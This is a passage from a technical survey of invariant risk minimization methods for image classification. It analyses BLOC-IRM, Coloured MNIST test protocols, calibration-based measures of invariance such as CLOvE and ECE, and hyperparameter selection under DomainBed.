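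Averaging alone barely changes the use of colour. When $\phi$ passes on both bits, the consensus head gives the digit a weight of 0.283 and the colour a weight of 0.604, compared with 0.291 and 0.598 under ERM. Any invariance in BLOC-IRM must therefore come from the penalty.

Finding the exact best heads after every change to $\phi$ would take too much computation. BLOC-IRM instead approximates each head with $K$ gradient steps and differentiates through those steps, a technique called gradient unrolling. Zhang and colleagues used $K = 1$ in all their experiments. With plain gradient steps and a learning rate of $\eta$, one round of training is:

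1. Starting from the current shared head $w_t$, take one step for each environment on that environment's loss, with $\phi_t$ fixed: $\tilde w^e = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w R^e(w_t\circ\phi_t)$.
2. Average the results to get $w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \tilde w^e$, and replace every environment's head with this average.
3. Take one gradient step on $\phi$ to lower the sum of the losses and the weighted penalties, both computed with the head $w_{t+1}$.

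### What a single inner step does

Zhang and colleagues do not give the following derivation, but it follows directly from their algorithm. Substituting step 1 into step 2 gives

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e\Big(w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w R^e(w_t\circ\phi_t)\Big) = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(w_t\circ\phi_t)\Big].$$

The right side is an ordinary gradient step for one shared head on the average loss. After the first round, all the heads start each round equal and take only one step before they are averaged again. With plain gradient descent, a single shared head would therefore give the same result as the separate heads. The same holds with momentum, because a momentum step is also linear in the gradients.

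BLOC-IRM is then close to IRMv0, which also trains one shared head and penalises its full gradient in each environment. In IRMv0, however, the penalty updates both the head and $\phi$, and with a penalty weight of $10^6$ it can easily dominate the head's updates. In BLOC-IRM, only the average loss updates the head, and the penalty updates only $\phi$. This is closer to the original IRM problem, in which $\phi$ determines the head.

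Gradient unrolling adds a second difference. Because $w_{t+1}$ depends on $\phi_t$ through step 1, the gradient for $\phi$ has an extra term. If $F$ is the objective in step 3 and $\bar R$ is the average loss, then

$$\frac{dF}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi} - \eta\,\big(\nabla_\phi\nabla_w \bar R\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}.$$

The extra term is proportional to the learning rate, which was 0.002 on Coloured MNIST and Coloured Fashion-MNIST. The term may matter more on the other datasets, where the rate started at 0.1.

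The third difference is that each head has its own optimiser. On the two coloured datasets this was Adam, which divides each step by the usual size of that head's gradient. Suppose the colour's weight is 0.75, so the derivatives are −0.05 and +0.15. Averaging these gradients would lower the weight. But if they persist, Adam turns them into opposite steps of about equal size, which cancel. The shared head then changes mainly in the weights whose gradients have the same sign across environments, much as in AND-mask.

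Training the head also allows the penalty to be reduced by scaling $\phi$ down and the head up, which IRMv1 prevented by fixing the head at 1. Suppose $\phi$ outputs 0.001 times the colour. The best heads for the two environments are 800 and 600, and their average of 700 still predicts 0.7 times the colour. The squared derivative in each environment is $10^{-8}$, or 0.01 after multiplication by $\lambda = 10^6$. Adding the average loss of 0.255 gives 0.265, which is below the invariant digit predictor's 0.375. Minimising the exact objective therefore selects colour, although heads trained in small steps may never grow large enough to reach this solution. IRMv0 has the same problem.

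### Results on seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared BLOC-IRM with ERM and seven IRM methods over ten runs, using small batches. They could vary the spurious correlation in five of the datasets, so for those they averaged accuracy over 19 test environments. Two of these datasets are CIFAR-MNIST, where the task is to tell birds from planes and the misleading cue is the digit 0 or 1, and CelebA, where the task is to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs and the misleading cue is hair colour. For VLCS and PACS, they trained on three environments and tested on new images from all four. All values, including the accuracy gaps, are percentages.

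| Dataset | ERM | IRMv0 | Best other IRM method | BLOC-IRM | Gap, ERM | Gap, BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 49.19 | 68.37 | 68.81 | 69.47 | 90.72 | 1.04 |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 49.77 | 69.07 | 68.79 | 69.43 | 88.62 | 1.14 |
| Coloured Object | 41.11 | 62.39 | 65.11 | 65.97 | 86.43 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.39 | 60.14 | 62.99 | 63.69 | 85.53 | 4.89 |
| CelebA | 72.38 | 72.42 | 72.93 | 73.35 | 10.73 | 8.79 |
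| VLCS | 63.23 | 62.59 | 63.44 | 63.62 | 12.39 | 11.55 |
| PACS | 69.95 | 68.72 | 70.21 | 70.31 | 14.32 | 14.73 |

BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on every dataset. On the four datasets with artificial correlations, it beat ERM by 20 to 25 points, but the other IRM methods achieved most of that gain. Its lead over ERM was 0.97 points on CelebA, 0.39 on VLCS and 0.36 on PACS. On PACS, its accuracy gap was slightly larger than ERM's, and its 0.10-point lead over Fishr is well within the variation between runs. Three of the four test environments in PACS and VLCS were also training environments, so their averages mostly measure accuracy in environments seen during training.

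The improvement held when Zhang and colleagues changed the training environments in Coloured MNIST. With two environments, at colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.15, BLOC-IRM scored 68.7% and the next best method 67.4%. With a third environment at 0.2, the scores were 68.9% and 68.1%. They also made some labels, digits or colours more common than others in the two coloured datasets. BLOC-IRM came first in five of these six tests. In the other, it scored 66.3% and came second to REx, which scored 66.5%.

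### Which part of the method helps

Zhang and colleagues also replaced BLOC-IRM's penalty with those of IRMv1, REx and Fishr. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for each original method, then for the same penalty with the consensus head. For BLOC-IRM's own penalty, the original method is IRMv0.

| Penalty | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Object | CIFAR-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient (IRMv0) | 68.37 → 69.47 | 62.39 → 65.97 | 60.14 → 63.69 |
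| IRMv1 | 68.33 → 67.14 | 64.42 → 63.38 | 61.49 → 61.13 |
| REx | 68.42 → 62.71 | 63.37 → 60.31 | 62.32 → 59.39 |
| Fishr | 68.69 → 63.25 | 64.07 → 61.17 | 61.79 → 60.86 |

The consensus head improved the full-gradient penalty on all three datasets and made every other penalty worse. Poor tuning may explain some of the declines, because a weight that suits one penalty may not suit another. But the results don't support the idea that averaging is useful in itself. They better fit the derivation, in which the consensus head is mostly an ERM head and the benefit comes from how the full-gradient penalty acts on $\phi$.

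A direct test would be to train IRMv0 with the penalty's gradient blocked from reaching the head. If this matched BLOC-IRM, neither the separate optimisers nor gradient unrolling would be necessary. Small differences in accuracy call for caution, because Sparse IRM's accuracy on CIFAR-MNIST is 62.16% in the main comparison but 62.87% in the comparison of penalties. That discrepancy is as large as BLOC-IRM's lead over the next best method on that dataset.

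### The low-noise failure case

BLOC-IRM also did better than IRMv1 in the low-noise environments of Kamath and colleagues' counterexample. It averaged 84.22% accuracy, compared with 83.09% for ERM and 76.89% for IRMv1. Its accuracy gap was about 11 points, compared with almost 14 for ERM and almost 28 for IRMv1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method can avoid the failure because its heads can be nonlinear. But the failure remains if the head is a single linear layer, as in most image classifiers. A representation can put the spurious two-bit predictor in one feature and zeros in the rest. A weight of 1 on that feature is then optimal among linear heads in both environments, so the consensus head uses the same weight and the penalty is zero.

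In the two-bit version, the flaw changes only the model's confidence, so we cannot tell from the accuracy results whether BLOC-IRM avoids it. An 11-point gap does show that the network still relied on colour. Zhang and colleagues consider the advantage over ERM too small to count as a solution.

### Results from another group

An independent comparison gave much worse results on natural images. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis measured these test accuracies over three runs:

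| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 30.9 ± 0.6% | 64.7 ± 0.5% | 67.2 ± 0.4% |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 28.4 ± 0.1% | 74.3 ± 1.1% | 67.3 ± 2.2% |
| PACS | 76.7 ± 0.6% | 75.5 ± 1.4% | 71.3 ± 1.9% |
| VLCS | 57.7 ± 0.3% | 58.4 ± 0.5% | 51.2 ± 5.4% |

BLOC-IRM scored more than five points below ERM on PACS and more than six below on VLCS. It beat IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST but lost to it by seven points on the clothing version. Its average calibration error was lower than IRMv1's, at 15.1% against 16.4%.

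The set-ups differ too much for this to be a direct replication. Yoshida and Slavakis tested on one unseen environment, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over all four. Yoshida and Slavakis also used Adam and a penalty weight of 1 on PACS and VLCS, while Zhang and colleagues give a weight of $10^6$ for BLOC-IRM. Even so, a lead of less than half a point in one set-up and a loss of five or six points in another do not show a dependable advantage over ERM.

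## Choosing test environments and a measure of invariance

The usual Coloured MNIST test evaluates a trained model in one environment, where the colour flip rate $\beta$ is 0.9. The choice of that environment can determine which method looks best. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods trained on full batches. At $\beta = 0.9$, IRM games had the highest accuracy, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. Below $\beta = 0.4$, the order was reversed.

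### Why the ranking reverses

For a fixed model, expected accuracy on Coloured MNIST is a straight line in $\beta$. Colour matches the label in a share $1-\beta$ of the images and contradicts it in the rest. If the model's accuracy is $A_{\text{match}}$ on the matching images and $A_{\text{clash}}$ on the others, then

$$\text{accuracy}(\beta) = (1-\beta)\,A_{\text{match}} + \beta\,A_{\text{clash}}.$$

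A flat line means accuracy does not depend on whether colour matches the label. The line falls if the model uses colour as it did in training. It rises if the model reverses the correlation, treating red as a sign of label 0 although red went with label 1 in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains earlier plots of such lines, which get flatter as the REx penalty gets stronger.

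Testing only at $\beta = 0.9$ favours a rule that predicts the label from reversed colour. The table gives the expected accuracy of five simple rules with 25% label noise. Its last three columns cover $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Rule | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | Average | Best minus worst | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| Colour as in training | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90 | 5% |
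| Reversed colour | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90 | 5% |
| Digit for a random 90% of images, reversed colour for the rest | 68.5% | 76.5% | 72.5% | 9 | 68% |
| Same answer every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The mixed rule beats the perfect digit reader at $\beta = 0.9$, although it is less accurate on average and less invariant.

Something similar seems to have happened with IRM games. Zhang and colleagues' published averages and accuracy gaps are enough to reconstruct approximate lines for the three methods:

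| Method | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.9$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 65.6% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 67.13% |
| Fishr | 65.1% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 67.05% |
| IRM games | 61.6% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 65.53% |

The observed rankings are possible only if the lines for Fishr and IRM games rise. The rankings would be the same whether IRMv1's line rose or fell, because reversing it would only swap its values at 0.1 and 0.9. Less than a point separates the methods at 0.9, but IRM games are four points behind IRMv1 at 0.1. The order of IRMv1 and Fishr is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report a higher full-batch average for Fishr elsewhere, 67.49%, and with that average Fishr would stay ahead of IRMv1 until $\beta$ fell to about 0.16.

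Ahuja and colleagues stop training IRM games when training accuracy is low. This rule may contribute to the rising line, because a model that has started to use colour in reverse also has low training accuracy.

### The protocol with 19 environments

Zhang and colleagues propose testing at $\beta = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 0.95$ and reporting two scores. *Average accuracy* is the mean over the 19 environments, and the *accuracy gap* is the best accuracy among them minus the worst. The test values include the training values 0.1 and 0.2, but the test data are newly generated.

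The colour-only rule has an accuracy of $1-\beta$, so it scores 95% in the easiest environment and 5% in the hardest. Its average is 50% and its gap is 90 points. ERM behaved almost exactly like this rule, with a measured average of 49.19 ± 1.89% and a gap of 90.72 ± 2.08 points. No fixed model can have an expected gap above 90 points on this grid, because $A_{\text{match}}$ and $A_{\text{clash}}$ differ by at most 100 points and $\beta$ varies by only 0.9. The extra 0.72 points must therefore come from variation between the test samples. The greyscale network's gap of 0.32 points also indicates sampling error, since that network receives no colour information.

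Because the line is straight, the 19 results contain little more information than two would. The average equals the accuracy at $\beta = 0.5$, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference between $A_{\text{match}}$ and $A_{\text{clash}}$. Testing each image once in red and once in green would give both scores. The extra environments mainly reduce sampling error and make the result easier to see in a plot.

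The average is still a sensible score on this grid. At $\beta = 0.5$ colour is unrelated to the label, so using it cannot raise accuracy, and no model's expected accuracy can exceed 75%. The usefulness of the average depends on the grid being symmetric about 0.5. If the grid stopped at 0.45, the colour-only rule would also average 75%, as much as a perfect digit reader, and its gap would shrink to 40 points. If the grid stopped at 0.3, the colour-only rule would average 82.5%.

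Neither score is enough alone, because the table of rules shows that a constant answer has the same gap as the perfect digit reader and the same average as the colour-only rule. Researchers who report both scores must still decide how to weigh one against the other. On Coloured Object, for example, BLOC-IRM had the higher average (65.97%, against 65.11% for Bayesian IRM), but Bayesian IRM had the smaller gap (3.31 points, against 4.10).

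### When worst-case accuracy is the better score

Worst-case accuracy combines average accuracy and the accuracy gap, and it fits IRM's original aim of low risk in the worst environment. On the symmetric grid, it is about the average minus half the gap. For Coloured Object, this estimate is 63.9% for BLOC-IRM and 63.5% for Bayesian IRM. Among the seven earlier methods trained on Coloured MNIST with small batches, IRMv0 ranks fifth by average accuracy but third by this estimate, although only a few tenths of a percentage point separate it from its neighbours.

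Worst-environment accuracy is the better score when nobody knows how often each environment will occur, or when success elsewhere cannot make up for a serious failure in one environment. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model gains nothing from the model's high accuracy at other hospitals. If the frequencies are known, an average weighted by them is more informative.

The worst case must also cover environments outside the training range. In the REx plots for Coloured MNIST, the penalty weight with the lowest worst-case loss over the two training environments was not the one whose loss varied least across all the environments plotted. Stronger penalties raised the training losses but made the model more consistent outside the training range.

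Worst-case accuracy also has a weakness when some environments are harder for reasons unrelated to spurious features. A sketch may contain less information than a photograph, for example, so the lowest score reflects that difficulty, and a method can have a large accuracy gap without using any spurious correlation. REx has the same problem during training, because its penalty does not separate noisy data from a poor fit and may force equally bad predictions in every environment.

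On PACS and VLCS, where no parameter like $\beta$ controls the spurious correlation, average accuracy can hide a failure in an unseen domain. Zhang and colleagues tested on four domains in each dataset, but only one was unseen in training (photographs in PACS and the SUN collection in VLCS). A model that lost eight points of accuracy in the unseen domain would lose only two on average, and a gain of under three points in each training domain would hide the loss completely. The gap between the best and worst domains can also miss the loss, since both may be training domains. With natural benchmarks, researchers can instead hold out each domain in turn and report the held-out score separately.

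### Equal accuracy without invariance

IRM requires $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\phi(X)]$ to be the same in every environment. Even a perfect score on the 19 environments would not prove this, because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each output falls on.

Kamath and colleagues' low-noise counterexample shows that equal accuracy across environments can hide poor calibration. Scalar-head IRM has 90% accuracy there at every $\beta$. Converted to probabilities, its outputs of 0.9557 (when colour and digit agree) and 0.2943 (when they disagree) correspond to confidences of 97.8% and 64.7%. At $\beta = 0.9$, the answers with 97.8% confidence are right only half the time, while those with 64.7% confidence are right 98.8% of the time.

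Invariance does not imply equal accuracy either. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on clear digits and 60% on smudged ones, and its answers are correct at those rates in every environment. If 80% of the digits are clear in one environment and 20% in another, its accuracy is 84% in the first and 66% in the second, solely because the mix of images differs.

### Calibration in every environment

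A measure closer to IRM's definition is *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. For labels 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ is calibrated in environment $e$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid f(X)=a] = a$$

for every output $a$ that it produces there. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, illustrate the link to spurious correlations with two hospitals. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. The same output then means different things in different places, which suggests that the classifier relies on an unstable feature.

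If a classifier is calibrated in every training environment, the left side of the equation equals $a$ in all of them, so the classifier's output satisfies the invariance condition. Wald and colleagues also proved a converse. An invariant classifier need not be calibrated, but applying a single function to its outputs calibrates it in every training environment without raising its squared error in any of them. The function replaces each output with the observed frequency of label 1 for that output. Invariance guarantees that this frequency is the same in every training environment, so the same function works in all of them.

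Their main theorem concerns linear classifiers on normally distributed features, with unlimited data. Some features are invariant, and the means and covariances of the $d_s$ spurious ones vary between environments. If the classifier gives the invariant features weights $w_c$ and the spurious ones weights $w_s$, calibration requires the ratio

$$\frac{w_c\cdot\mu_c + w_s\cdot\mu_s^e}{w_c^\top\Sigma_c w_c + w_s^\top\Sigma_s^e w_s}$$

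to be the same in every environment $e$. The numerator is half the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. Together they determine how quickly the odds of label 1 rise with the score. Each environment adds one equation, and with more than $2d_s$ sufficiently varied environments, the only solutions have $w_s = 0$.

With three spurious features, Wald and colleagues' theorem requires seven environments. Five can be enough if the spurious features are independent and have equal variances within each environment. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' similar model, IRM needed four. Calibration thus avoids the two-bit failure but still needs many environments. Wald and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation, not full justification, for using calibration with neural networks.

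Whether calibration carries over to a new environment depends on how that environment relates to the training ones. According to *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), a model that is well calibrated in every training domain is likely to be calibrated in a new one that resembles a mixture of them. The usual Coloured MNIST test environment is not such a mixture, because its $\beta$ of 0.9 lies far outside the training range of 0.1 to 0.2. A model that is exactly calibrated in both training environments is still calibrated in the test environment, because the test distribution equals 8 times the second training distribution minus 7 times the first, and the calibration condition is linear in the distribution. But calibration errors of one percentage point in each training environment can grow to as much as 15 points in the test environment.

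### A training penalty for calibration

Wald and colleagues turned the idea into a penalty called CLOvE, for "calibration loss over environments". Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer on example $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each environment with $m$ examples, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j), \qquad k(p,p') = e^{-2.5(p-p')^2}.$$

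Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weight times the sum of the environments' penalties. The function $k$ gives more weight to pairs of examples with similar confidence, so that overconfidence at one level cannot fully cancel underconfidence at another. Suppose the model is underconfident by 0.1 on half the examples, at a confidence of 0.55, and overconfident by 0.1 on the rest, at 0.95. The average error is zero, but the penalty is about 0.0017. The penalty would be 0.0084 if the model were overconfident by 0.1 at both levels, so opposite errors still partly cancel.

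Like IRMv1's squared gradient, this formula is biased in small batches, because it also pairs each example with itself. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 75% confident has an expected penalty of $0.1875/m$. For a batch of 64, the size that Wald and colleagues used on natural data, the penalty is 0.0029, more than the miscalibration in the example contributes.

In the two-bit environments where IRMv1 fails, only the digit-only predictor and a constant predictor have zero CLOvE penalty in both training environments. Of these, the digit-only predictor has the lower ordinary loss. On Coloured MNIST images, Wald and colleagues trained 100 models with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, and measured calibration on held-out data from the training environments. Average calibration error predicted test accuracy much better than the IRMv1 penalty did, with a correlation of −0.92 compared with −0.59.

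On three WILDS datasets, they started from ERM models and compared CLOvE with two simpler corrections that adjust only the models' outputs. *Naive calibration* fits an increasing function to the pooled outputs, while *robust calibration* fits one that minimises the squared error in the worst environment. FMoW contains satellite images, and its scores are for the worst unseen region.

| Dataset | ERM | Naive calibration | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
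|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains are large, but not all of them are evidence of greater invariance. Naive calibration produced about 80% of CLOvE's gain on CivilComments without using the environment labels. It applies an increasing function to the model's output, which in a two-class task like this one can move the threshold between the classes but cannot change how the model ranks its inputs. Wald and colleagues also fitted the corrections on a validation set that the original models had not been trained on, so CLOvE, which retrains the top layers, benefited from extra labelled data. The comparison on Camelyon17 is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points for ERM over four runs.

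### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ examples fall in bin $b$. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on 60 images and gets 48 right, and 60% confidence on 40 images and gets 26 right. The differences are 10 and 5 points, and the ECE is $0.6\times10 + 0.4\times5 = 8$ points.

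Applied to the low-noise counterexample, ECE detects what accuracy misses:

| Environment $(\alpha,\beta)$ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Training (0.1, 0.2) | 90% | 1.5 points |
| Training (0.1, 0.25) | 90% | 4.0 points |
| Test (0.1, 0.9) | 90% | 36.5 points |

The errors in training are small, however, and a researcher without access to the test environment could easily overlook them.

### Comparing IRM variants by calibration

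In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) measured invariance by the variance of ECE across environments. They reasoned that an invariant model's accuracy at each confidence level is the same in every environment, so its overconfidence should be too. Besides PACS and VLCS, they used Rotated MNIST, whose environments differ in the angle of the digits. To compare the methods at similar test accuracy, they stopped training at a chosen validation accuracy. The table gives the variance of ECE in squared percentage points, averaged over three runs. IB-IRM is IRMv1 with the information bottleneck.

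| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average variance | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 | 77.4% |
| IRMv1 | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 | 78.1% |
| IB-IRM | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 | 76.8% |
| Bayesian IRM | 1.85 | 45.78 | 12.84 | 20.16 | 75.0% |
| IRM games | 4.37 | 16.73 | 6.49 | 9.22 | 76.7% |
| Pareto IRM | 11.17 | 6.19 | 33.50 | 16.95 | 75.5% |

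IRMv1 had the highest average accuracy but the least consistent calibration, mainly because of its results on VLCS. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM comes closest to IRM's aim, but its average variance is slightly higher than that of IRM games. IB-IRM does have the lowest average (8.90, against 10.10 for IRM games) under *adaptive calibration error*, which puts equal numbers of examples in each bin. The best method therefore depends on the binning, and also on the dataset, since Pareto IRM did best on PACS and worst on Rotated MNIST.

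The results differed on Coloured MNIST, where they chose models by test accuracy. IRMv1, IB-IRM, Bayesian IRM and Pareto IRM had similar calibration errors in training and test environments. ERM was much worse calibrated at test time, and IRM games were unstable. Stronger IRMv1 and bottleneck penalties improved test calibration.

Equal ECE is a weaker condition than invariance, though. In the two-hospital example, the classifier is overconfident by five points in one hospital and underconfident by five in the other. Its ECE is five points in both, so the variance across hospitals is zero, even though this pattern suggests a spurious correlation. Yoshida and Naganuma exclude such cases by assuming that models are always overconfident. Even then, a model that is overconfident on clear digits in one environment and on smudged digits in another can have the same ECE in both.

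An invariant model can also have unequal ECE. If the model above were overconfident by 10 points on smudged digits in every environment, its ECE would be 2 points where 20% of the digits are smudged and 8 points where 80% are.

### Binning and uninformative predictors

Errors of opposite sign can cancel in wide bins, while narrow bins contain few examples and add noise. With 100 examples in a bin and a true accuracy of 75%, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average difference of about 3.5 points between accuracy and confidence by chance. Environments with fewer images therefore tend to have a higher ECE, which adds to the variance that Yoshida and Naganuma measure. Grouping by confidence also mixes the two classes, so their errors can cancel too. A model that is always 90% confident has an ECE of zero if it gives both answers equally often and is right 80% of the time when it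 answers 1 and every time when it answers 0.

More basically, a predictor can be calibrated without being useful. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, which later scored IRM variants by both accuracy and calibration, notes that random predictions also satisfy the invariance condition. A model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated wherever the two labels are equally common. This makes it harder to interpret the finding that stronger penalties improve calibration, because such penalties can also push outputs towards 0.5, as IRMv1's squared penalty did in Huh and Baidya's experiments. In Yoshida and Naganuma's bottleneck experiments, however, test accuracy also rose, so outputs moving towards 0.5 cannot fully explain the better calibration.

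The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, captures both properties. It is the sum of a calibration term, which measures how far the outputs are from the true frequencies, and a *refinement* term, which is low when the outputs separate the two labels well. At $\beta = 0.9$ with 25% label noise, three simple predictors score as follows. The colour-only predictor outputs 0.85 or 0.15, the correct frequencies for the pooled training data.

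| Predictor | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Colour only | 0.5625 | 0.09 | 0.6525 |

Calibration alone cannot distinguish the digit predictor from the constant one. Using only refinement would favour colour, because colour is highly informative at $\beta = 0.9$ when reversed.

A more direct test of invariance would compare how often the label is 1 at each output level across environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues' original plots did, without reducing each environment to a single ECE. If every environment used the same bins, this comparison would detect the two-hospital case and would not penalise a model for being equally overconfident in all environments. It would still test only the final output. A representation $\phi$ can contain colour information that the current head ignores,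 and a new head trained on the same features could use it.

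## Choosing hyperparameters without seeing the test environment

Every method described so far requires choosing settings such as the penalty weight, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up. In ordinary machine learning, researchers set aside part of the training data for validation and keep the settings that score best on it. This works because the validation data resemble the test data, which is not the case in Coloured MNIST. On held-out images from the two training environments, a model that uses only colour is 85% accurate on average and a perfect digit reader is 75% accurate, so validation selects the colour model. On held-out images from the test environment, the digit reader is 75% accurate and the colour model 10%, but selecting a model on those images uses data from an environment that is supposed to be unseen until the final evaluation.

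How researchers chose hyperparameters affects several of the results above, since some used test accuracy and others used validation data that still contained the shortcut.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions. Its software, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets: Coloured MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home (household objects in four visual styles), Terra Incognita (animals at four camera-trap locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). Each domain in a dataset serves in turn as the test domain, while the network trains on the others. The three domains of Coloured MNIST have colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

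For each method and test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. It trains on 80% of each training domain and uses the remaining 20% for selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include the luck of the search. This took 45,900 trained networks. They compared three model selection rules:

- *Training-domain validation* pools the held-out data from all the training domains and keeps the model with the highest accuracy. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
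- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average then produce a final model trained on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from one distribution over domains.
- *Test-domain validation*, or oracle selection, keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. Each method gets only 20 looks at those data, one per combination of settings, and always after a fixed number of training steps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark.

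The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The middle columns cover only the Coloured MNIST domain in which colour misleads.

| Selection rule | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Flip rate 0.9, ERM | Flip rate 0.9, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
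| Test-domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Training-domain and test-domain validation choose from the same 20 runs, so the search had already produced IRM models that mostly ignored colour, and training-domain validation discarded them. Test-domain validation also raised ERM's accuracy in the reversed domain from 10% to 30%. That gain came from selection alone, since ERM has no invariance penalty. IRM's remaining 35-point lead over ERM is better evidence that the penalty worked.

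The Coloured MNIST average hides most of this, because only the reversed domain tests for the shortcut. When the test domain has a flip rate of 0.2, the training domains have rates of 0.1 and 0.9. Colour then matches the label in exactly half of the pooled images, so it doesn't help ERM predict the label, and ERM reaches about 73% accuracy. The same is approximately true when the test domain has a rate of 0.1. A method that relies completely on colour whenever it is useful in training can therefore still average 52%.

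Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did even worse than training-domain validation, probably because it favours settings under which the network learns nothing. Suppose the test domain has a flip rate of 0.1, which leaves domains with rates of 0.2 and 0.9 for training. A network trained only on the 0.2 domain learns to follow colour and is right 10% of the time on the 0.9 domain. A network trained only on the 0.9 domain learns to reverse colour and is right 20% of the time on the 0.2 domain. Settings that let the network learn well therefore average 15%, while settings under which it learns nothing average 50% and are selected. Consistent with this, both ERM and IRM scored between 46% and 50% in the two easy domains. The procedure also disables IRM, because IRM's penalty compares environments and each training run has only one.

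The differences on the other datasets are small, except on DomainNet. Under training-domain validation, IRM scored 35.7% there against ERM's 41.2%, and this gap accounts for more than 80% of IRM's deficit in the overall average. IRM was slightly ahead on VLCS and Terra Incognita. Under test-domain validation, IRM had the higher overall average, but only because of Coloured MNIST. ERM led by about 1.8 points over the other six datasets.

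No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against an earlier best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that other methods might improve with the same changes.

### Whether each method needs its own rule

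Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its proposers specify how to choose its hyperparameters. They regard this choice as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Like any learning problem, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Methods make different assumptions, so any single rule favours some over others. Researchers who use test data to choose hyperparameters should say so and limit their access to it.

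One reply is that the demand cannot be met, because no rule based on training domains can favour invariance when the shortcut helps in all of them. This is true of rules that use only accuracy. In both of the usual Coloured MNIST training environments, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so selecting by average or worst-environment accuracy favours models that rely on colour. An IRM model can score highest under these rules only if its penalty has failed to stop it relying on colour.

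However, the reply is too strong for rules that compare the environments with each other. A model that uses colour differs in accuracy by 10 points between the two training environments, while one that uses the digit is equally accurate in both. With 5,000 validation images from each environment, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.9 points, so the contrast would be easy to see. One could keep only the models whose accuracies differ by less than, say, two points, and choose the most accurate of those. That rule rejects the colour model and prefers the digit model to one that always gives the same answer, which is only 50% accurate. The link that Wald and colleagues found between calibration in the training environments and test accuracy also suggests that comparing training environments can help with model selection.

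Such a rule relies on IRM's assumption that stable relationships will persist, which is the kind of explicit assumption Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask for. The rule fails when that assumption is false. For example, if label noise differed between the environments by ten points, the rule would reject the digit reader too. The two-point limit is also a new hyperparameter, although sampling error gives some guidance for setting it.

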